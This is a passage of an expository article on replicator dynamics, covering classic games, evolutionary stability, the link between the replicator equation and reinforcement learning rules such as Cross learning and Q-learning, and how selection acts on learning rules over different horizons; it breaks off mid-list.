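# Replicator dynamics and selection among types of learning agents

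## Games, populations and the replicator equation

Replicator dynamics is a family of mathematical models of competition between types. A population contains several types of agent, which earn payoffs by interacting with one another, and the types that earn more than average grow as a share of the population. Biologists devised these models in the 1970s to study fights between animals, and economists, anthropologists and philosophers have since applied them to human behaviour. In the simplest versions, no agent changes its behaviour during its life. Many animals, people and computer programs, however, learn from experience. Models of selection among learning agents include both this learning and the spread of the more successful types of learner. They use a few concepts from game theory.

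### Three games

A game consists of players, the options open to each, called strategies, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. If a game has two players in the same position, unlike a buyer and a seller, one payoff table A serves for both. Its entry aᵢⱼ is what a player earns by using strategy i against someone who uses strategy j.

| Game | Strategies | 1 meets 1 | 1 meets 2 | 2 meets 1 | 2 meets 2 |
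|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 cooperate, 2 defect | 10 | −5 | 15 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 1 stag, 2 hare | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Hawk-dove | 1 Hawk, 2 Dove | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each number is the payoff of whoever comes first in the column heading.

The prisoner's dilemma in the table comes from Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*. Two strangers decide, separately and anonymously, whether to give the other 15 dollars at a cost of 5 dollars to themselves. The general version, the donation game, has a benefit b and a smaller cost c. Two cooperators earn b − c each, a cooperator who meets a defector earns −c, the defector earns b, and two defectors earn 0. Whatever the partner does, a player earns c more by defecting. So both defect and earn nothing, although each would have earned 10 dollars if both had cooperated.

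Sigmund points out that kindness does not resolve the dilemma, because payoffs in classical game theory already include any concern a player has for the other. In models of selection, a payoff instead measures success in leaving offspring or attracting imitators, and an agent may aim at something else.

In the stag hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag gives a hunter the highest payoff if the partner also hunts stag and the lowest if the partner hunts hare.

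Hawk-dove comes from biology. Hawks escalate a fight until someone is hurt, and Doves retreat when the opponent gets rough. If the prize is worth G and an injury costs C, with C larger than G, a Hawk earns (G − C)/2 against a Hawk and G against a Dove, and a Dove earns 0 against a Hawk and G/2 against a Dove. Setting G = 2 and C = 4 and adding one point to every entry gives the numbers in the table. The snowdrift game has the same structure. In Sigmund's version, two players receive 40 dollars each if at least one of them pays a 30-dollar fee, which they split if both are willing to pay. Each would rather leave the fee to the other, but paying it alone still leaves a player with 10 dollars, which is better than nothing.

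### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only one in the prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt has one where both hunt stag and another where both hunt hare. In hawk-dove the best reply is always the opposite of what the opponent does, but in a population of indistinguishable players nobody can tell who should play Hawk. The relevant equilibrium is therefore one in which everyone follows the same strategy, which has to be a mixed strategy, one that chooses at random. With the numbers above, each player plays Hawk half the time.

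Nash equilibrium is too weak a test for a population because it allows strategies that a rare newcomer can match. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), two players earn 2 each if both choose the first strategy and 1 each otherwise. Everyone choosing the second strategy is a Nash equilibrium. But a newcomer who chooses the first does no worse than the rest, and once there are two such newcomers, they earn more when they meet each other, so their strategy spreads.

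Evolutionary stability closes the gap. Write π(s|t) for the payoff of strategy s against strategy t. A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy t, one of two things holds:

- π(s|s) > π(t|s), so that the newcomer does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
- π(s|s) = π(t|s) and π(s|t) > π(t|t), so that the newcomer ties against the residents but does worse than they do against other newcomers.

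The half-and-half mixture in hawk-dove is stable by the second route. Against it, every strategy earns 1.5. Against a pure Hawk, the mixture earns 0.5 where another Hawk would earn 0, and against a pure Dove it earns 2.5 where another Dove would earn 2. Newcomers who mix in other proportions also earn less against each other than the half-and-half mixture earns against them. A stable strategy doesn't always give the best outcome. In the stag hunt, hunting hare is as stable as hunting stag, though everyone earns less.

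### Deriving the equation

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, introduced evolutionary game theory to explain why animals of one species seldom fight to the death. They argued that "limited war" benefits the individual animal as well as the species. Many biologists had attributed the restraint to the good of the species. Maynard Smith and Price analysed which strategies could resist newcomers, but they had no equation for change over time. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker supplied one in 1978, and it was named the replicator equation in 1983.

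The derivation takes a few lines. Let nᵢ be the number of agents of type i, N the size of the whole population, and xᵢ = nᵢ/N the type's share. In a large population where agents meet at random, an agent of type i meets type j with probability xⱼ, so its expected payoff, written (Ax)ᵢ, is the sum of aᵢⱼxⱼ over all types j. Weighting each type's payoff by its share gives the population average, x·Ax. Now let each type multiply at a rate equal to its payoff, so that nᵢ′ = nᵢ(Ax)ᵢ, where the prime marks a rate of change. The population as a whole then grows at the average rate, N′ = N(x·Ax), and the quotient rule for xᵢ = nᵢ/N gives

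xᵢ′ = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax].

A type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Adding the same amount to every payoff does not change that difference, so the extra point in the hawk-dove table does not affect the dynamics.

The replicator equation can also arise from imitation, without births or deaths. Suppose that agents occasionally look at another agent at random and, if that agent earned more, copy its type with a probability proportional to the difference. The net flow from type j to type i is then proportional to xᵢxⱼ times type i's payoff minus type j's. Summing over all j gives the replicator equation, up to a constant that only sets the speed. The textbook chapter *Mean Dynamics* derives this result and shows that it also holds when agents compare the outcomes of single matches instead of average payoffs.

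The exact copying rule matters, though. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) show in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that if agents copy anyone who earned more, by whatever margin, a type grows when it beats the median payoff rather than the mean.

When generations do not overlap, the corresponding rule is

xᵢ(next) = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ + w]/[x·Ax + w],

where w is a background payoff large enough to keep every term positive. With three or more types this version can behave more wildly than the continuous one, and even a strategy that always earns less than another can survive. A larger w makes each step smaller and tames the difference.

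### Hawk-dove by hand

Let x be the share of Hawks. A Hawk earns 0 from the fraction x of its meetings and 3 from the rest, which comes to 3 − 3x. A Dove earns x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − x. With two types the replicator equation reduces to x(1 − x) times the payoff difference, so

x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The last factor is positive when the Hawks' share is below one half and negative when it is above. If 10% of the population are Hawks, they earn 2.7, the Doves earn 1.9 and the average is 1.98. In the generation-by-generation version with w = 0, the Hawks' share rises to 0.1 × 2.7/1.98, or 13.6%, after one generation and to 18% after two. It keeps rising until it reaches one half, where both types earn 1.5.

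Each agent in an all-Dove population would earn 2, so selection has made the average agent a quarter worse off. Average payoff is sure to rise only in special cases, such as games in which the two players always receive equal payoffs.

### Four outcomes with two types

Any game between two types reduces to two numbers. Let α be the advantage of type 1 over type 2 when type 1 is very rare (the entry for 1 meeting 2, minus the entry for 2 meeting 2), and let β be the advantage of type 2 when type 2 is very rare. Then

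x′ = x(1 − x)[α − (α + β)x],

where x is the share of type 1. A positive α means that type 1 can invade, that is, grow from a tiny share in a population of type 2. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish four cases.

| Outcome | Signs | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | α and β opposite | Prisoner's dilemma: α = −5, β = 5 | Everyone defects |
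| Coexistence | both positive | Hawk-dove: α = 1, β = 1 | Half Hawks, half Doves |
| Bistability | both negative | Stag hunt: α = −3, β = −1 | All stag from a starting share above 3/4, all hare from below |
| Neutrality | both zero | Two types with identical payoffs | Shares stay where they are |

The mixed rest point, where there is one, lies at α/(α + β). It attracts the population in coexistence and repels it in bistability, where the starting point determines which strategy takes over. In the stag hunt, the population converges to hare from three quarters of the possible starting points, although everyone hunting stag gives a higher payoff.

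Repeating a game can change it from one case to another. Sigmund lets pairs play the prisoner's dilemma for an average of m rounds and compares always defecting with Tit For Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Two Tit For Tat players each earn 10m, while a defector earns 15 against Tit For Tat in the first round and nothing after that. If m is above 1.5, the game is bistable, and Tit For Tat spreads once its share passes 1/(2(m − 1)). This threshold is one half for two rounds and under 6% for ten.

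The link to Nash equilibrium holds for any number of types. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the replicator equation, every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, and an evolutionarily stable strategy attracts all populations that start close enough to it. However, a population may never converge to a rest point.

### Cycles

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of cyclic competition. Each type beats one rival and loses to the other, so when one type becomes common, the type that beats it grows. If a win adds exactly as much payoff as a loss subtracts, the product of the shares, x₁x₂x₃, stays constant and the shares cycle indefinitely around one third each. If a win adds more than a loss subtracts, the cycles shrink towards equal shares. If a loss subtracts more, the cycles widen, and the population spends longer and longer close to a single type before moving quickly to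 the next.

Sigmund gives two biological examples of cycles among three types. Males of the lizard *Uta stansburiana* guard one female, guard several loosely, or sneak matings, and all three behaviors persist. Three strains of the bacterium *E. coli* (one makes a poison and its antidote, one only the antidote, one neither) form a similar cycle in the laboratory, but only one strain survives. With four or more types, the replicator equation can also produce chaos.

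### What the equation leaves out

The replicator equation never introduces new types. The change in each type's share is the share times its growth rate, so a share of zero stays at zero, and a population of only cooperators never gains a defector. Modellers get around this by adding a few agents of a new type and checking whether they invade, or by letting agents occasionally pick a strategy at random.

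The equation also leaves out chance, because it describes an infinitely large population. Among N agents, a single newcomer with no advantage takes over with probability 1/N, and a worse type can win by luck. Coexistence always ends eventually in a finite population, though Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time this takes grows exponentially with N. The equation is a good approximation when there are many agents, each revises rarely, and the time span is not too long.

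The outcome can also depend on who meets whom. Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players of the prisoner's dilemma on a grid where each met only its neighbours, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces the results. Defectors filled the grid within six generations, as the replicator equation predicts, when the payoffs were 2.8 for exploiting a cooperator, 1.1 for mutual cooperation, 0.1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. When the payoff for exploitation was only 1.2, cooperators survived in a repeating pattern, although defecting was still the better reply to either move.

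A less familiar assumption is that types differ only in their payoffs from the game. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) drop this assumption in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*. When population growth is limited, cooperators with a higher baseline growth rate can coexist with defectors, even if cooperators would die out based on payoffs alone.

### Strategy, learning rule and type

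So far, an agent's type and its strategy have been the same thing, but they differ for agents that learn. A strategy is what an agent does in a game, possibly depending on what has happened earlier in the game. Tit For Tat is a fixed strategy, because its rule for responding to the partner never changes. A learning rule is the procedure by which an agent changes its strategy with experience, for instance by trying small variations and keeping those that raise its payoff. A type is whatever agents inherit or copy and selection acts on. It may be a fixed strategy, a learning rule, an aim, or an AI model together with its prompt.

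A population of learners therefore changes in two ways. During a lifetime, agents change their strategies but keep their types. If everyone has the same learning rule, the types' shares do not change under the replicator equation, but the population may still shift from cooperation to defection as its members learn. Between lifetimes, the types' shares change according to the payoffs each type obtained through learning. The relative speed of the two processes can determine which type wins. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) examines selfish learners, agents that adopt a new strategy only if it raises their own payoff. It finds them prevalent when learning rules evolve about as fast as strategies do, but at a disadvantage in most games when the rules evolve much more slowly.

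## The replicator equation as a description of learning

The replicator equation can also describe one agent learning to play a game. Let xᵢ stand for the probability that the agent chooses action i, instead of the share of a population that always plays i. An action with a higher payoff than the agent's average becomes more likely, just as a type with a higher payoff than the population average gains share. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) matches the terms of evolutionary game theory to those of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error.

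| In a population | In a learning agent |
|---|---|
| Population | Agent |
| Type | Action |
| Share of a type | Probability of an action |
| Payoff, as success in spreading | Payoff, as reward |

Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved the mathematical link between learning and the replicator equation in 1997. They compared what happens in a decision maker's mind to evolution in a "population of ideas". Nicole, Sollich and Galla later turned this comparison into a model in *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (2016).

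A third reading compares selection to Bayes' rule, and *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) credits it to the statistician Cosma Shalizi. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the data, then rescales the results to add up to one. Selection does the same to shares, multiplying each by its payoff and then rescaling.

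### Cross learning

Börgers and Sarin's proof concerns Cross learning, a rule that John Cross proposed in 1973. The agent knows nothing about the game or the other player. It has a probability for each action, and after each round it raises the probability of the action it has just taken, in proportion to the payoff r. If it took action j, then

xⱼ ← xⱼ + αr(1 − xⱼ), and xᵢ ← xᵢ − αrxᵢ for every other action i.

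The step size α lies between 0 and 1, and Cross's original rule is the case α = 1. Payoffs must also lie between 0 and 1, or the probabilities could leave that range.

This example uses hawk-dove with the payoffs from the previous section, divided by three to fit the range. Both players choose Hawk with probability 0.1, and the learner's step size is 0.1. A round has four possible outcomes.

| Learner | Opponent | Chance | Payoff | Learner's new probability of Hawk |
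|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Hawk | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Hawk | Dove | 0.09 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Dove | Hawk | 0.09 | 1/3 | 0.0967 |
| Dove | Dove | 0.81 | 2/3 | 0.0933 |

The probability of Hawk falls in nine rounds out of ten. But the falls are tiny and the rise when Hawk beats Dove is large, so the probability rises by 0.0024 on average.

The general calculation has the same structure. Write uᵢ for the average payoff of action i against the opponent's current probabilities. With probability xᵢ the agent takes action i, and xᵢ rises by αuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. With probability xⱼ it takes some other action j, and xᵢ falls by αuⱼxᵢ. Adding these up gives an expected change of

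xᵢαuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼαuⱼxᵢ = αxᵢ[uᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼuⱼ].

For Hawk in the example this is 0.1 × 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.66), or 0.0024 again. The right-hand side is the replicator equation times α. The average payoff appears in it even though the agent never calculates that average. Any payoff above zero, even a low one, reinforces the action that earned it. Each action also loses probability whenever the agent takes a different one, and it loses more when the other actions earn high payoffs.

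As the step size α shrinks, with 1/α rounds counted as one unit of time, the agent's path approaches the solution of the replicator equation. This happens because each round changes the probabilities very little, so luck averages out over the many rounds in a unit of time. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that this result holds over any fixed, finite stretch of time. It doesn't cover where a learner with a small but positive step size ends up in the very long run. Over moderate periods the match is close. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners with a step size of 0.001 in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ. The simulated paths followed the equation precisely in all three.

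A pair of learners needs two equations, one for each player's probabilities, and this can change the outcome. If one player chooses Hawk with probability x and the other with probability y, then, apart from a constant that sets the speed,

x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y) and y′ = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

Suppose x starts slightly above y. The odds that the first player chooses Hawk then grow faster than the second player's, and the gap widens until the first always plays Hawk and the second always plays Dove. Both end up playing Hawk half the time only if they start out exactly alike. In a population of fixed Hawks and Doves, by contrast, the shares settle at one half from any mixed start.

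### Q-learning and mutation

Cross learning stores nothing except the action probabilities. Q-learning, one of the best-known reinforcement learning algorithms, stores an estimate Qᵢ of what each action pays. In a game without future states to plan for, the agent takes action i, receives r and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error:

Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + α(r − Qᵢ).

A Q-learning agent often chooses its next action by the softmax rule, which makes xᵢ, the probability of choosing action i, proportional to exp(Qᵢ/τ), where Qᵢ is the agent's estimate of that action's value. The temperature τ controls how much the agent explores. If it estimates a value of 2.7 for Hawk and 1.9 for Dove, it picks Hawk 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, 69% at a temperature of 1 and 52% at a temperature of 10.

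To find the equation for the probabilities, suppose for the moment that the agent corrects all its estimates at once, so that Qᵢ′ = α(uᵢ − Qᵢ). Under softmax, ln xᵢ equals Qᵢ/τ minus a quantity that is the same for every action. The growth rate of xᵢ is therefore the amount by which Qᵢ′/τ exceeds its average over the agent's actions. Substituting for Qᵢ′, and then for Qᵢ, gives an equation that Karl Tuyls and colleagues derived in 2003:

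xᵢ′ = (α/τ)xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay] − αxᵢ[ln xᵢ − Σₖ xₖ ln xₖ].

The part with the payoffs is the replicator equation. The part with the logarithms pushes all the probabilities towards equality, whatever the payoffs, by raising those of rare actions and lowering those of common ones, much as mutation keeps reintroducing rare types in a population.

The learner settles where xᵢ is proportional to exp(uᵢ/τ), which is not a Nash equilibrium unless the temperature τ approaches zero. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, defecting always pays 5 more than cooperating. Q-learners still cooperate 27% of the time at a temperature of 5, and 0.7% of the time at a temperature of 1, because their choices remain partly random.

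Exploration can also change which rest points are stable, a result that *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) credits to Stefanos Leonardos and Georgios Piliouras. For example, when two Q-learners play hawk-dove with the original payoffs (0, 3, 1 and 2) at temperatures below one half, one ends up playing mostly Hawk and the other mostly Dove. Above one half, exploration outweighs this tendency to split, and both settle on playing each action half the time.

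Forgetting has the same effect as exploring. Nicole and colleagues use Yuzuru Sato and James Crutchfield's model, in which agents add up what each action would have earned, giving less weight to older rounds. The model's small-step limit has the same two parts, and the part with the logarithms disappears if agents forget nothing.

Unlike in the derivation, a real Q-learning agent corrects only the estimate for the action it took. Estimates for rarely chosen actions therefore lag behind, and the equation only approximates the agent's learning. In 2010, Michael Kaisers and Tuyls proposed dividing the step size for an action by its current probability, so that rare actions get larger corrections. This variant, frequency-adjusted Q-learning, follows the equation in the limit.

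### What the limit hides

*A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) lists three steps that simplify Q-learning to the plain replicator equation: pass to continuous time, let experimentation become small, and make a mean-field simplification, which replaces random outcomes with averages.

Overshooting cannot occur in continuous time. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three processes that all become the replicator equation as the time step δ approaches zero: selection between generations, imitation of agents with higher payoffs, and exponential weights. Exponential weights is a learning rule that multiplies each action's probability by exp(δ × payoff) and then rescales. The paper studies games like hawk-dove, in which the replicator equation always leads to the mixed equilibrium.

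- Selection converges to the equilibrium at any step size.
- Imitation converges at every permitted step size if the equilibrium share lies below one third or above two thirds. Otherwise large steps make the equilibrium unstable, and if the share is close to one half they can lead to chaos, in which paths with nearly the same start repeatedly come together and separate.
- Exponential weights stops converging once the step size passes a threshold, and larger steps eventually lead to chaos, unless the game is exactly balanced between its two actions.

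Hawk-dove with the payoffs used here is balanced, and the threshold is δ = 4. At δ = 6, a population of identical learners jumps back and forth between about 7% and 93% Hawk. When nearly everyone plays Hawk, Dove has a much higher payoff, and all the learners switch at once.

Errors from even small steps accumulate in games with cycles. Garrido-Merchán ran exponential weights with a step size of 0.1 on rock-paper-scissors, for which the replicator equation keeps both players at a constant distance from equal probabilities. After 2,000 steps that distance, a sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, had grown from 0.036 to 1.2, and one player's probability of rock had drifted from 0.4 to 0.14. A common remedy is to use the average of all past play, which converges in such games. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, object that averages adapt slowly.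 If the game changes after *n* steps, shrinking the leftover bias to a tenth takes another 9*n* steps.

The replicator equation averages over chance, which hides the noise in each agent's experience. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) describes agents that update after a finite batch of rounds. With batches of five rounds, a hawk-dove player follows a jagged path where the equation gives a smooth one. Nicole and colleagues show that noise can have permanent effects. In their model a mind contains a finite number of ideas, one for each unit of probability, and successful ideas replace unsuccessful ones. Rare ideas get a bonus that corresponds to forgetting, and it works like mutation as long as no idea has died out. An idea whose count reaches zero can never return, because there are no copies left to receive the bonus, whereas mutation in a finite population would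 bring it back.

Researchers also differ on how to take the limit. Barfuss (2021) describes two methods in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*. One sends the learning rate to zero and obtains equations in continuous time. The other lets agents gather a batch of experience before each update and makes the batch infinitely large. The infinite batch removes the noise but keeps the steps finite, so these equations can still overshoot. Two papers may therefore report different "deterministic dynamics" for the same algorithm.

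### Large populations of learners

With two learners, two sets of probabilities describe the whole system. With a thousand, each agent has its own, and following them one by one soon becomes impractical. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, follow the distribution instead. Let p(x, t) be the proportion of agents whose learned parameters (their probabilities, or their Q-values) equal x at time t, and let f(x, t) be the speed at which such an agent's parameters change. Then, for a single parameter,

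∂p/∂t = −∂(pf)/∂x.

This equation describes how the density of agents along a line changes as they move, like the density of traffic on a road. The derivation assumes an infinite population in which all agents use the same learning rule with the same settings, and agents with equal parameters receive equal rewards. In simulations with Cross learning, Q-learning and gradient ascent, the equation described populations of just 1,000 agents well.

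Hawk-dove shows what the distribution adds. In the small-step limit, a Cross learner with Hawk probability x changes at the speed x(1 − x)(1 − 2m), where m is the average Hawk probability in the population. Averaging over all the learners gives

m′ = (1 − 2m)[m(1 − m) − V],

where V is the variance of x between agents. If all agents are identical, V is zero and the average follows the same equation as the share of Hawks among fixed types. The more the agents differ, the slower the population learns. If every agent has already settled on always playing Hawk or always playing Dove, V equals m(1 − m) and nobody changes at all, even if the Hawks earn far more. Selection, on the other hand, would act on that very population at full speed.

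Agents that copy one another get past this obstacle. Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, model small robots that must reach a shared goal without a central controller. Each robot has a policy, a set of numbers that governs its movement, and a memory that averages its recent experience. It computes a reward from the memory. When two robots meet, the one with the higher reward is more likely to act as teacher, and the other copies both its policy and its memory. Policies also change at random from time to time. If robots respond only weakly to differences in reward, the proportion φ of robots with policy P obeys

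∂φ/∂t = k[R(P) − R̄]φ + D ∂²φ/∂P²,

where R(P) is the average reward of robots with that policy, R̄ is the average over all robots, k sets the speed of teaching and D the rate of random change.

The bracket is the selection term of the replicator equation, and here it results from the robots' copying and remembering. Evolutionary models usually start from a given payoff for each type, whereas R(P) depends on what the robots have experienced so far. If the reward falls with the square of the distance from a target, R(P) equals the reward at the average memory minus the variance of the memories. Policies that produce erratic experience therefore score worse, and the population can settle slightly off target. Selection shifts the average policy in proportion to the covariance between policy and reward, so robots with identical policies learn nothing by copying one another.

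### Populations with more than one learning rule

Everyone in these populations learns in the same way. In *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, Golman (2010) asked what happens if agents mix two rules. Under both, an agent occasionally observes another agent at random and may copy its action. With proportional imitation, the chance of copying rises steadily with the payoff of the observed action, which leads to the replicator equation. With imitate-the-best, the agent copies only if that action is currently the best reply to the population. Agents use proportional imitation with probability p and imitate-the-best otherwise.

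Golman's game has five actions and a parameter N that makes some payoffs extreme:

- Action 1 pays N against action 5 and nothing against the others.
- Action 2 pays ln N, except against actions 3 and 4, where it loses almost N.
- Action 3 pays about 1 against actions 3 and 4, and nothing otherwise.
- Action 4 pays almost 1 against everything.
- Action 5 loses N² against everything.

From nearly all starting points, as N grows, imitate-the-best leads the whole population to action 2, proportional imitation leads it to action 3, and any mixture of the two leads it to action 4.

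Action 1 spreads at first in all three cases because it exploits action 5, but it loses its advantage as action 5 disappears. Under imitate-the-best, agents abandon actions 3 and 4 as fast as action 5, which allows action 2 to spread. Under proportional imitation, action 5 does so badly that every other action does well by comparison. Enough agents keep playing actions 3 and 4 to give action 2 a very low payoff, and action 3 then beats action 4 because it needs only a few agents playing it to start spreading. In the mixture, enough agents still play actions 3 and 4 to rule out action 2, but by then action 4 is too common for action 3 to overtake it.

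So a small share of agents using a second rule can move a population to an equilibrium that neither rule would reach alone. The game is contrived, and the result holds in the limit of large N, so at any given N a small enough share could make no difference. Golman also notes that the two rules often lead to similar outcomes in other games. But the example shows that a population in which most agents use one rule need not behave like a population in which all of them do.

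Agents can also differ in how fast they learn. In *Heterogeneity, Reinforcement Learning and Chaos in Population Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues consider commuters who choose between two roads, each of which gets slower as more people use it. All use exponential weights, but with different learning rates and initial preferences. If every learning rate is below 8, in units that also reflect how quickly the roads fill up, traffic always settles where both roads are equally slow. Many combinations of individual habits produce that division of traffic, and the initial preferences determine which one emerges. If the roads differ and all learning rates are high enough, traffic becomes chaotic.

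One of their examples has two equally large groups, one of which learns three times as fast as the other. Raising both learning rates together takes the system from a stable state to chaos. The number of commuters on each road and the travel time still average out to their equilibrium values over time, but each group's own average differs from its equilibrium value. In another example, with 999 groups, the total number of commuters on each road also averages out to its equilibrium value. An observer who recorded only the long-run averages of total traffic and travel time would conclude that the commuters had reached equilibrium.

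### Similar equations, different processes

In Golman's model and the commuter model, the proportions of the learning rules stay fixed. Selection, the subject of the next section, is a separate process that changes those proportions. It is easy to confuse with learning because the equations look very similar.

Changes in an agent's action probabilities need not match changes in the population shares of types. The hawk-dove game has already given two examples: a pair of learners can split into a Hawk and a Dove, and selection can continue in a population of settled Hawks and Doves after learning has stopped. A model of one process is therefore not evidence about the other. If Q-learners come to cooperate in a simulation, that is evidence about how they behave with each other during a lifetime. Whether they would spread among agents with other learning rules depends on what they earn against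 those agents, which the simulation didn't measure. Likewise, the spread of a cooperative type under selection does not imply that any agent would learn to cooperate.

The hawk-dove pair also shows why the success of an action is weak evidence for the success of a learning rule. Both agents use the same rule, but one ends up earning 3 points a round and the other 1. Selection among learning rules would depend on how their average, 2 points, compares with what other rules earn.

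## How a lifetime of learning becomes a payoff for selection

Modellers predict which learning rule will spread by first working out what the users of each rule earn against one another, then applying the replicator equation. Dridi and Lehmann (2014), in *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules*, distinguish a behavioural timescale, on which individuals learn, from a generational timescale, on which selection acts on their rules. In their model, adults interact for T periods, produce offspring according to their gains and losses, and die. A fixed number of the offspring become the next adults, inheriting their parents' learning rules but not what their parents learned.

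### The two-level model

The general procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the types, which may be learning rules, fixed strategies or both.
2. Pair an agent of type i with an agent of type j, for every combination of types, including two agents of the same type.
3. Let each pair play and learn for n steps.
4. Repeat this with many pairs and average what type i earned against type j. The average is the entry aᵢⱼ(n) in the payoff table between types.
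5. Use this table in the replicator equation to find how the types' shares change.
6. If the entries depend on the shares, recalculate the table whenever the shares change.

The number n is the learning horizon. Each horizon has its own payoff table, so the same types in the same game can produce dominance, coexistence or bistability depending on n. Learning plays no further part after step 4, because the replicator equation uses only the average payoffs. For example, if two hawk-dove learners end up earning 3 and 1, the table contains only their average, 2.

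A type can be a whole computer program. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, filled a table with the win rates of several versions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) recommends simulated tables for games with too many possible actions to list, and uses styles of play as the types. Names for such a table include supergame, meta-game and empirical game. When agents meet in groups, the table needs a row for each mix of types within a group. Six players and three types give 28 mixes, compared with 729 ways of assigning a type to each player.

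Step 5 can happen without births and deaths. In *Evolving Rules* (2025), competing firms switch between two learning rules according to each rule's average past profits.

### A learner that copies its partner

The simplest useful example has two types of agent, which play a donation game in fixed pairs for T rounds. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. One type always defects. The other is a minimal learner that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move.

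This learner behaves exactly like Tit For Tat, which is a fixed strategy if "strategy" means a plan for the whole repeated game. If it means only the current move, copying is a rule for changing strategy, and Dridi and Lehmann list Tit For Tat as a special case of a broad family of learning rules. The arithmetic is the same under both definitions.

Two learners cooperate in every round and earn 1 each per round. A learner that meets a defector loses 1 in the first round and gets nothing afterwards, while the defector gains 2 once. Over n rounds, the learner therefore averages −1/n per round and the defector 2/n.

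| | Against a learner | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | 1 | −1/T |
| Defector | 2/T | 0 |

If x is the share of learners, a learner earns x − (1 − x)/T on average and a defector earns 2x/T. The replicator equation becomes

x′ = x(1 − x)[(T − 1)x − 1]/T.

For T above 2, learners spread once their share of the population exceeds 1/(T − 1). The threshold is 50% for three rounds, 10% for eleven and 1% for 101. With one or two rounds, defectors take over from any mixed population. If 20% of the population are learners and T is 11, learners earn 0.127 per round and defectors earn 0.036, so learners spread. With T = 3, the same population would lose its learners.

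These cases differ only in the horizon. A learner loses payoff while finding out that its opponent is a defector, and a longer lifetime spreads that loss over more rounds. It also gives two learners more time to benefit from each other. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* finds a similar reversal, in which selfish learners do better over short horizons and fairness-seeking learners do better over long ones.

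In a mixed pair, the learner earns less than the defector no matter how long they play. Learners can still spread, because selection depends on each type's average payoff over all its meetings, not on who earns more within a pair.

The result also depends on which part of the lifetime counts. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* uses the payoff that a pair has reached after n steps and ignores what the agents earned before that. If only the last round counted in the copying example, a learner and a defector would both earn 0 against each other whenever T is at least 2, and learners would spread from any starting share. Averaging over the lifetime makes sense for an animal that goes hungry while it learns, while the final payoff is more suitable for a program that finishes training before anyone uses it.

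### When selection does not wait

The procedure assumes a separation of timescales, in which learning finishes before the shares of the types change noticeably. Selecting agents before they have played enough games is one way to break this assumption. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, in *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, simulated 100 agents with fixed strategies. Between replacements, s randomly chosen pairs played a game. An agent then reproduced with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its copy replaced a random agent.

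In their stag hunt, with many games between replacements, stag hunters took over when they started above about 49% of the population. The threshold rose as the number of games between replacements, s, fell, and at s = 1 hare hunters won from almost any starting mix. In their snowdrift game, a mixture of about 19% cooperators and the rest defectors lasted a long time at s = 100 but disappeared at s = 5.

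When s = 1, only two agents have any payoff, so one of them must reproduce. If they are of the same type, that type gains a copy whatever they earned, so only payoffs between unlike types affect the outcome. Because copying learners do well only through what they earn from each other, defectors would have the advantage for any T if selection acted after each pair's lifetime. Adding a constant to keep all payoffs positive does not change this.

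A more drastic departure is to let agents copy a strategy and a learning rule at the same moment. Moyano and Sánchez (2008), in *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied three rules:

- Unconditional imitation copies the most successful neighbour, if that neighbour earned more.
- The replicator rule picks a neighbour at random and, if it earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference.
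- The Moran rule copies a neighbour with a probability proportional to that neighbour's payoff, so it sometimes copies one that did worse.

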